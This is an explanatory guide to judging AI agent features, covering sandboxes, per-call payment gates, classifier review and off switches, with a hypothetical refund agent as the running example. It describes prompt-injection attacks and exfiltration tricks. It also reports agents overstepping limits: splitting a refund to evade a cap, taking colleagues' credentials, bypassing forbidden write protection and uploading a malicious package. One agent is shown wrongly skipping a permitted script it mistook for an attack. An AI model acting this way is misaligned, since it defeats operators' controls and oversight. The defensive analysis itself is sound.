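# What to ask about an AI agent feature before building on it: sandboxing, logging, limits and off switches

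## What an agent feature is made of and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task over several steps instead of giving a single answer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines it as a model that directs its own processes and tool use rather than following a fixed script. An agent feature is an agent built into a larger product, such as customer support or expense claims. Unlike a chatbot that only gives the customer text, it can also send emails, change records or move money, usually with the credentials of the company running it. A team therefore has to find out the worst the feature could do, and what would stop it, before building much on top of it.

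For example, a company that sells software subscriptions might want an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. Company rules let it refund up to $500, and anything larger goes to the billing staff. The team wants it to settle ordinary requests correctly without staff time, and the feature's core value is the share of requests it settles that way.

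### The parts

The model only reads and writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as one to refund $40 to a particular account, and other software, called the harness, carries out the request. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, maintains state and produces effects outside itself. The refund agent's harness holds the company's instructions, gives them to the model with the ticket, receives each tool call and determines whether to run it.

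The $500 rule can be a sentence in the model's instructions or a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the payment service. The sentence only influences what the model writes, while the code blocks a $501 refund whatever the model writes.

Tools are the functions that the harness offers to the model, which here are reading a ticket, looking up an account, issuing a refund and sending a reply. A product can connect them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets a program list its tools and the arguments each one takes. The protocol covers how to describe and call a tool, but Zhou, Chai and colleagues note in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) that it does not specify what procedure to follow with the tools.

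The tools use credentials, such as the key to the company's payment account. The key is the same for every customer's ticket, so a payment service that checks only the key cannot distinguish a proper refund from an improper one. Memory is text the harness saves from one session and loads into a later one, such as a note that a customer prefers refunds by card. Outside content is everything the agent reads that the company did not write, including tickets, attachments and web pages. Anyone with access to the support form can add to this content by submitting a ticket.

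### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that she paid twice for a $40 plan. The harness joins the company's instructions, the list of tools and the ticket into one text and passes it to the model. The model writes a tool call to look up her account. The harness runs the call with the company's credentials and adds the account record to the text. The record shows two $40 charges, so the model writes another tool call to refund one of them. The harness sends it to the payment service, which issues the refund and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a reply to the customer, and the loop ends.

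Zhou and colleagues describe the general cycle as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. The harness also has to stop the cycle, because a loop with no limit on steps or cost can run indefinitely.

The model receives the instructions, ticket and account record as one piece of text, which is why a stranger's ticket can influence the agent. The last chance to prevent a bad refund is after the model writes the call and before the harness runs it.

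### Mistakes, injections and overeager agents

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's March 2026 account of a safety feature in its coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: honest mistakes, prompt injection, overeager behaviour and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see the last of these in practice.

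An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. One user of Anthropic's agent said "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. A refund agent can similarly confuse two customers called J. Martin. An agent can also give a customer false information. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Facebook's support agent invented a ticket number for a customer in April 2026, and that Air Canada was held liable in 2024 for wrong information from its chatbot. If the refund agent tells a customer that $300 is on its way, the company may owe the customer that money.

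In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A ticket might end with a fake note from the billing department saying that refunds for this customer now go to a different card. The attack can work because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. SQL injection is an older attack that inserts commands into a database query, and programmers know how to prevent it. According to the NCSC post, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely.

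Developers have nevertheless made such attacks much harder, at least on the best models. In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for a support agent, since a ticket form lets a stranger keep trying.

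Cheaper models did far worse in a benchmark where hidden text presented a forbidden action as a step that the user's task required. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports that twelve low-cost models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. The test harness prevented these attempts from having any real effect. But companies will be tempted to use low-cost models for high-volume support work. The attack has also worked outside the laboratory. The OECD's incident entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) describes attackers extracting data from Microsoft's and Salesforce's agent platforms through public forms. Both companies have issued patches.

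An agent can also mistake its operator's instructions for an attack. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which a support agent with a $500 refund limit handled a customer on an $899 plan. The agent correctly escalated the case. But its operator had also told it to go through a retention script first, offering alternatives to a refund, and the agent skipped the script because it mistook the wording for a prompt injection.

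Overeager behaviour is harder to recognise, because the agent has interpreted the request correctly and is working to fulfil it. If the payment gate rejects the $899 refund, for example, the agent might issue one refund of $500 and another of $399, or use a billing manager's access token that it finds in an old note. Either way, the customer gets the refund she asked for, but the agent has bypassed the company's limit.

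Developers have reported similar conduct in their own models. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job alive. Lim and Neo also tested three other models on 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway and had a separate model play the user and the tools from there. In one scenario, the agent's own credential failed while a named colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. The agents misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model.

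The product around the model makes a large difference to how often an agent oversteps. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 trials of harmless tasks on four coding agents. Three products with permissive defaults overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

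Stating the limits explicitly helps a good deal. On paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left out what the user had authorised, and in none when the prompt included it. But some models ignore even an explicit ban. In Lim and Neo's tests, Kimi K3 kept bypassing a file's write protection after the project's instructions forbade it, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it entirely. All these figures come from coding agents, which can use a command line and a file system to get around obstacles. A refund agent with four tools has fewer ways to do that, so it probably oversteps less often, though neither study tested one.

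Extreme overeagerness can become misalignment. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Waiting for a stronger model may not fix the milder cases either. In its May post on containment, Anthropic observed that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down.

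### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job needs. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. The refund agent needs to read only the account of the customer who wrote the ticket. It needs to refund charges, but not to change an email address or add a new payout destination. These limits reduce the damage from all the failures above because they apply whatever caused the bad tool call. They can also make a feature easier to release. Anthropic remarks that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six national agencies, describes how the compromise of a support-ticket agent could spread to billing and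 refunds without such limits.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manages to misuse. The survey credits the idea to Hardy in 1988. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the term exactly for agents. Let R be the set of pairs that match a person or program with a resource it may use. The agent is a confused deputy when it uses a resource on the user's behalf and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which may open it, answers him.

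An attacker can misuse an agent's access without hiding any text. The Executive Brief's *Meta's AI support agent let attackers steal Instagram accounts*, relaying a June 2026 report by 404 Media, describes attackers who asked Meta's support agent for help and got it to change the email addresses on other people's accounts. The accounts they took over included the dormant Obama White House account. The NCSC regards prompt injection itself as a confused-deputy problem, in which the model is an inherently confusable deputy.

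Least privilege does not solve the problem, because a refund agent needs the refund tool. Each use of the tool must also be checked to confirm that the agent may send that amount to that account for that customer. Mellafe Zuvic calls this per-call authorisation and distinguishes it from capability gating, which only determines which tools the model can call. An audit of the public code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents found capability gating in all three but no per-call authorisation by default. In a test with a mock merchant, LangChain's default code ran a call from a scripted model output to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

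Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a gate that denies any call unless it passes every check:

- The tool is on the operator's list.
- Restricted arguments, such as the destination account, match values the operator has verified.
- The amount *a* is a finite number with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ the ceiling.
- An action that needs one carries an idempotency key, an identifier that keeps the same payment from going through twice.

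Any error also counts as a denial. ScopeGate blocked the payout call and all 48 hand-made attempts to get past it. Those tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". The operator has to write the policy and keep it out of the model's reach, or an injection could change the policy as well as the request. Even then, a limit on each call would allow both halves of the split $899 refund, so catching it requires a running total.

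### What the vendor supplies and what falls to the developer

The team with the refund agent therefore has several questions to settle before building. Can the team confine the feature to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach? Can it switch off the risky tools? Who or what approves a large refund? Will the logs show what the agent did? Can the team cap how much money the agent pays out, and stop it in the middle of a run? Can the agent still settle ordinary refunds with these controls in place?

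The answer depends partly on who supplies the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared four vendors' documentation as of May 2026.

| Vendor | Permissions on tool calls | Sandbox | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Enforces the format of arguments; its computer-use tool adds injection classifiers and confirmation steps | Customer builds it; Anthropic offers a reference container for computer use | Throttles, suspends or terminates customers who break its usage policy |
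| OpenAI | Enforces the format of arguments; its developer kit adds checks on tools and human approvals | Supplies one, with files, a shell and snapshots | Gives notice before retiring a model |
| Google Vertex AI | Validates the format of arguments | Offers a network perimeter and quotas for a code-execution sandbox | Follows standard retirement procedures; can revoke access to certain advanced models |
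| AWS Bedrock | Lets the customer define sets of actions and scope access by identity | Customer builds it | Follows standard retirement procedures |

Ansari rates all of these mechanisms as deployable today, meaning that some commercial version of each is in production, though it may be incomplete. Most tool permissions, for example, enforce only the format of a call, so the vendor's software would reject a refund whose amount is a word but accept a correctly formatted refund to the wrong account. The developer is responsible for the company's refund policy and the gate that enforces it, as well as for choosing the tools, setting the scope of the payment key and deciding what goes into memory.

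Ansari's comparison is probably too strict about sandboxes. Ansari credits only OpenAI with a sandbox of its own, yet also lists Google's quotas for running code in a sandbox. BestHub's *From Harness Design to Managed Agents* describes an Anthropic service, Managed Agents, that supplies an isolated environment, the harness and an append-only log of events. A team that uses such a service gives the vendor control of more of the agent's parts, and should ask the vendor about them.

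The vendors' limits and off switches mostly work at the account level. All four cap the rate of requests to the model, which doesn't limit the refunds an agent pays out. Their stopping procedures let them suspend a customer or withdraw a model, often after notice. If the refund agent starts paying the wrong people, the developer needs a switch in the harness that halts that agent, or a payment key that someone on call can revoke.

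## Four views of when an agent feature is fit to build on

People who build, attack and advise on agents disagree about which control a team should insist on before it starts building. Some want hard limits in software outside the model. Others would let a second model review the agent's actions, and others want a person to approve the serious ones. Several governments advise keeping agents away from serious work for now.

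### Limits outside the model

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Even an agent without an email tool can send the data by loading an image, because the image's web address can contain the stolen text.

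Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", doubts that a developer can solve the problem by telling the model to ignore instructions in tickets, because attackers can phrase those instructions in endless ways. He is equally suspicious of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each malicious ticket had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, someone who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Willison's remedy is to remove one of the three capabilities, so he would first ask what the agent can access and where it can send data.

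The refund agent has the full trifecta, since it reads strangers' tickets, looks up accounts and sends replies. Limiting replies to the person who wrote the ticket would not help much, because that person may be the attacker. Restricting lookups to the writer's own account helps more, because a successful injection then gets her only her own records, as long as the company has confirmed who she is.

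The trifecta is about stolen data, however, and a refund agent can also lose money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
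- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a customer's balance. A new session starts with an empty context, so text from an earlier ticket can't influence it. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should run only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check.

The refund agent needs all three. The company can't accept tickets only from people it trusts, and every refund uses the payment account. The team can still restrict how the agent uses that account by adding a gate that enforces the $500 limit and the destination card and passes everything else to the billing staff. Meta prefers to satisfy the rule with ordinary software checks and human approval, and this design uses both.

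Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* because it included changes of state. He later added a correction, noting that Meta's diagram wrongly marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that sees no private data but can extend any subscription could still give free months to anyone who asks cleverly. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule also doesn't prevent accidental mistakes, since an agent could satisfy it completely and still refund the wrong J. Martin.

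The evidence for distrusting the model was very strong in 2025. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from that October whose 14 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks as they went, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) found newer models more robust, to varying degrees, in simulations of life support, but it still recommends that the decision about which channels may change a critical duty be made outside the model.

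Limits outside the model can have flaws too. Anthropic's chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, which should have stopped it from putting private data into an address. But it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* how Ayush Paul exploited this with a site that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The site told the assistant to spell out the user's name by following the links, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. A developer could find and permanently fix this kind of flaw, unlike a model's susceptibility to clever wording.

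### Automated review

An approval prompt offers no protection if the user approves it without reading it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

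Anthropic's alternative is classifier review, in which a separate model checks proposed tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking a person. Anthropic made this the default on most of its plans in August 2026, partly because the classifier had caught dangerous commands far more often than people did in a study of 1,053 paid testers.

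OpenAI built a similar mode for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent prompts make users less safe, because frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits at all. Codex runs in a sandbox, and only actions that would cross its boundary go to the reviewing model. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

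| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted a person 720 times instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues also say the reviewer should be separate from the agent, because the agent's training pushes it to finish the task and it may treat an approval step as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

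This camp therefore wants to know who will actually examine each risky action and how often they miss one. The vendors' published figures are good but well short of perfect. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, and Anthropic reported in March that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Neither company offers its reviewer as a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

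The results are better against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against three of Anthropic's newer models running in auto mode. But the firm had tuned the attacks against an older model, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the newer ones. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts. But he doubts that any reviewer could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions say to download model files before running the tests, and the download command is malicious. He is therefore looking for ways to run agents without any access that could do harm.

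The coding tools' reviewers check an action partly against what the user asked for, because a coding agent should normally obey its user. But a refund agent's user is a customer, who may be lying. A reviewer that approved whatever the customer requested would also approve fraudulent refunds, so the team would have to write one that judges refunds against company policy and the account record. The published miss rates are weak evidence of how well that reviewer would work.

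### A person who answers for the action

An agent's action can be correct even though nobody authorized it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the price is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, and the company only asked the agent to process invoices. OpenAI would let routine invoices through and send the renewal to someone else for approval.

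The argument for involving a person is that someone must be accountable for such commitments, and an agent can't be. In *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (2025), Ruchika Joshi, a fellow at the policy group Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that most developers disclaim responsibility in their terms of use. She adds that the European Union had recently dropped a proposed directive that would have let consumers sue over harm caused by AI developers, providers or users. Joshi wants developers to accept more of the responsibility. For now, much of it stays with the company that deploys the agent, as OpenAI tells its business customers. Air Canada, for example, was held responsible for wrong information from its chatbot.

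A team that takes this view first lists the actions that a named person must approve, then checks whether the product waits for that approval. Joshi describes a user who asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find the cheapest eggs at a nearby shop. Operator bought a dozen for $31 without asking. OpenAI had said that Operator would seek confirmation before a purchase, but nothing reliably enforced that rule.

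Joshi acknowledges that needing a person's approval at every step erodes the main reason for using an agent. OpenAI's guide calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers, and the refund agent does all three on almost every ticket. A payment limit in software can be an independent check, so the guide doesn't require a person for each one. If it did, the billing staff would be back to handling every refund and the feature would lose its core value. The company could take responsibility for a policy covering refunds up to $500 and have a billing manager approve larger ones individually.

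### Low-risk work for now

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five national cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also said never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The agencies argue that nobody can yet assess these systems well enough to trust them with more. Agents may combine tools in ways their designers didn't foresee, and may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The security tools and standards for agents are immature. A list of safeguards therefore can't establish that a feature is safe, so the agencies start with the job and how much harm the agent could do in it.

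They also suggest considering other ways to do the job, including dropping a process that isn't worth much. That is good advice for the subscription company, because a short script could find customers who were charged twice on the same day and refund them before they complain. The script wouldn't need a language model, so nothing written in a ticket could change what it does.

Read strictly, the guidance would rule out the refund agent, which moves money and reads customers' records. But the agencies also describe organisations gradually giving an agent more access as they gain experience with it, and taking access away after failures. The company could have the agent draft replies and recommend refunds while staff issue them. If staff rarely changed its recommendations over several months, the agent could start issuing refunds under $50. The agencies don't say how much evidence should justify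 each step, which is the hardest part of the decision.

Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a stronger argument about one kind of agent. They rank systems by how much the model controls:

| What the model controls | Their term |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the program runs | Simple processor |
| Which of two paths the program takes | Router |
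| Which function to run, and with what arguments | Tool call |
| Which steps to take, and when to stop | Multi-step agent |
| The code itself, which it writes and runs | Fully autonomous agent |

They argue that risk to people rises with each step, because people give up more control. At the highest level, a system can write and run code beyond any constraints set in advance, so it could override the controls that remain. They find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit at that level, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error.

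Their argument doesn't count against building the refund agent, a multi-step agent whose developers decide which tools exist. It applies more to coding agents, but the claim that they have no clear benefit looks much weaker now. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, and those agents routinely write and run code. But most of them do so inside a sandbox or under review, so they aren't fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition. An agent with its sandbox and permission checks switched off comes much closer to meeting it.

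### When few checks are enough

The case for running an agent with few checks is strong when the team can throw away the result and start again. Willison says he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, though the risks worry him. Anthropic's auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside a project, because version control lets the user see and undo them. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that browses the web in a restrictive sandbox, with no saved logins and little private information. A prompt injection may still take over this agent, but the attacker could steal little.

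The refund team could do the same with a test shop, filling it with invented customers, connecting it to a payment service that moves no real money, and letting the agent run all night. Interrupting the agent would only delay finding its mistakes. Willison's correction to the Rule of Two still applies, since an agent with open internet access could send spam or attack someone else's system from inside the test shop. Credentials can also let an agent do harm outside a test environment. Willison advises that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

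### One refund under each view

None of these people has ruled on this particular refund agent, but their principles give fairly clear answers:

| View | Refund of a $40 duplicate charge | Refund of $899 | Any refund in the test shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits outside the model | Goes ahead if the gate confirms the charge and the card | The gate blocks it | Goes ahead |
| Automated review | Goes ahead unless the reviewer objects | The reviewer blocks it as against policy | Goes ahead, mostly without review |
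| A person approves | Depends on where the company sets its threshold | A billing manager decides | Goes ahead |
| Low-risk work only | The agent drafts it and staff issue it, at least at first | Staff handle it | Goes ahead, and is a good place to start |

Everyone would keep the agent from issuing the $899 refund on its own and let the test shop run without interruption. They disagree about the $40 refund, where the feature most has to be useful because most of the tickets will look like that one.

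Real products already combine these approaches. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review* changes only the reviewer, so Codex keeps the same sandbox and gains no new permissions. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises fixing the sandbox's boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve more. Anthropic's permission rules run before its classifier, except for rules broad enough to let any code through. OpenAI's enterprise guide states that a reviewing model should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

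For the refund agent, a reviewing model could look for odd requests among those the gate allows, such as a third request in a month to refund a "duplicate" charge. Billing staff would see only refunds above $500 and those the reviewer flagged. The company could introduce this in stages, starting in the test shop.

### What they still disagree about

How much to restrict an agent depends on how much useful work the restrictions prevent. Willison thinks that cutting off the routes by which data could leave usually interferes least with that work. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outbound network requests, but the company's head of security said it wasn't meant for everyone, because users lose some functions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) that some interference is unavoidable. Suppose an email asks for a travel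 refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. If the agent accepts such statements, an attacker can make one up, but if it ignores them all, it will refuse people who really do have approval. No fixed rule avoids both errors when the agent has only the email to go on. A company can reduce the problem by recording approvals in its billing system and having the gate check there, but somebody has to build that, and it won't cover every exception.

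The 97% approval rate counts against relying on people to catch dangerous actions, but Anthropic's own data hint that the problem is partly what people have to read. Users of its coding agent rejected 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A billing manager who sees four large refunds a day, each with the account history beside it, may be a much better reviewer than a programmer facing a hundredth shell command. The case for human approval depends on this being true, because otherwise the manager can be blamed for a bad refund but does little to prevent one.

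Some of these safeguards work only after the agent has acted, so speed matters. The six agencies warn that an agent can work faster than people can monitor it, and that its logs may be too large and repetitive to show what went wrong. An off switch can also fail to stop everything. OpenAI points out that ending a task may not cancel an access token the agent has already passed to another service, and that cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way. The company can let the agent issue more refunds unreviewed if it can detect and reverse a bad one within minutes, but it needs stricter limits beforehand if the money will be gone by the time anyone looks.

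There is little direct evidence that features that do well on all these questions have fewer incidents. The Rule of Two rests on reasoning about how an attack proceeds, and the agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios. Anthropic's data come closest to measuring this in real use. Among coding sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

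## Can the feature be confined?

A sandbox's limits apply whatever the model does, so they can stop harm that a reviewer would have no reason to suspect. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt described routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the agent's user, so it didn't look like an attack. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials file or to unknown addresses would still have prevented the leak.

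### Limits on files, networks and credentials

A program normally has all the access of the person who started it. If a coding agent runs a project's tests on a developer's laptop, the test script can open her saved passwords as easily as the project's files. A sandbox makes the operating system check each attempt at access against a list of limits.

According to Anthropic's documentation for the sandbox in Claude Code, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's folder and a temporary folder, unless the user adds more. The same limits apply to every program the command starts, so a script can't avoid them by launching another script. But by default a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, so the user has to list the ones to protect.

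The command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested site against an allowlist. The allowlist starts empty. When a command requests a new site, the user or a reviewing model decides whether to allow it, unless an administrator has set the proxy to refuse all unlisted sites. These limits break some legitimate software. For example, most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to a permitted server.

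Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that the agent reads. If the sandbox restricts only files, the agent can still send everything it can read to the attacker's server. If the sandbox restricts only the network, the agent can alter a script that the computer will later run outside the sandbox, and that script can send the data. The agent could also edit the settings file that contains its own allowlist. Claude Code therefore stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings and certain start-up scripts, even in folders where they can otherwise write.

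Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, because an agent can't leak a key it never had. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends that the agent send its requests to a proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. The web version of Claude Code does this for git, the program developers use to share code. Inside the sandbox, git has only a limited credential. The proxy checks that credential, confirms that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch of the project, and then attaches the real credential.

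OpenAI gives similar advice for its agent service, telling customers to keep their main application key out of the agent's environment. Code that the agent writes can read a key stored there, so OpenAI provides a separate one that can only connect the environment to the service.

But hiding a key from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If a proxy adds the payment key to every request it receives, a refund agent that has never seen the key can still refund the wrong customer. The git proxy is safer because it checks the branch as well as the credential.

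### Levels of isolation

Programs open files, start other programs and send data by asking the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how directly the agent's code can reach the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. Anthropic's deployment guide compares four levels:

| Level | What it shares with the host | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and whichever files the rules leave open | Very little speed, and little work to set up |
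| Container, such as Docker | The kernel, though the container has its own view of files, programs and network | Little speed, but its strength depends on the setup |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Much less of the kernel, because gVisor handles most requests itself | Almost nothing for pure calculation; simple requests to the kernel take about twice as long; heavy opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
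| Virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware and the software that divides it up, but not the kernel | More overhead and setup in general, though Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds under 5 MiB of memory |

A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code out of the container. The software that runs containers can have flaws too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites one in runc, which many agent sandboxes depend on. The flaw, which runc's developers have since fixed, let a specially made container reach the host's files. With gVisor, an attacker would have to break gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw there doesn't directly expose the host. Anthropic says virtual machines aren't automatically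 safer than gVisor, because they also depend on complicated software.

The right level of confinement depends on what the agent runs and who is supervising it. Anthropic uses gVisor when its chat assistant runs code on the company's servers, where it also has to keep customers isolated from one another. Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine and uses operating-system restrictions. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, partly because an office worker can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

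In Anthropic's experience, these widely used isolation tools have been dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy the company wrote itself. A team with limited time for security review should therefore spend most of it on its own code and settings.

Agents broke out of test sandboxes in 2026, so a team should also limit what an agent could do if it got out. Outside security researchers also demonstrated vulnerabilities in three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, at the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 contest, according to Rashidi. The rules excluded attacks that relied on an unsafe mode or merely got a model to write something it shouldn't.

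### Where the boundary runs

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, and the programs those commands start. But the agent's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox. So do local tool servers, which connect the agent to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points.

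If a developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder of customer data, the agent can still open the folder with its file-reading tool unless a separate permission rule forbids it. Likewise, restricting commands to an allowlist of sites doesn't limit the web tool. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that commands and the file-reading tool can reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

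A team can sandbox the whole agent rather than only its shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists a container, a virtual machine and a free tool that applies operating-system restrictions to all of Claude Code among the options. It advises against relying on the shell sandbox alone when nobody is watching the agent.

The shell sandbox is also an opt-in control, meaning that it does nothing until someone turns it on. Even then, it has several exceptions:

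- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless a setting tells it to stop instead.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In the mode that skips permission checks, this happens without a prompt.
- If the user has already approved a type of command, that approval also covers running it outside.
- On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment.

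An administrator can require Claude Code's sandbox for a whole company and stop Claude Code from trying to run commands outside it. A buyer who asks only whether there is a sandbox would not learn about these controls.

Other agents have similar gaps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source assistants that run on a user's machine and can add skills written by strangers. IronClaw confines a tool when it runs the tool directly but not when it goes through a tool server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which avoids most of these problems, and was the only one of the four that filtered network traffic across all its channels. The paper concludes that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect has to pass through it, because an attacker can otherwise use any route left open.

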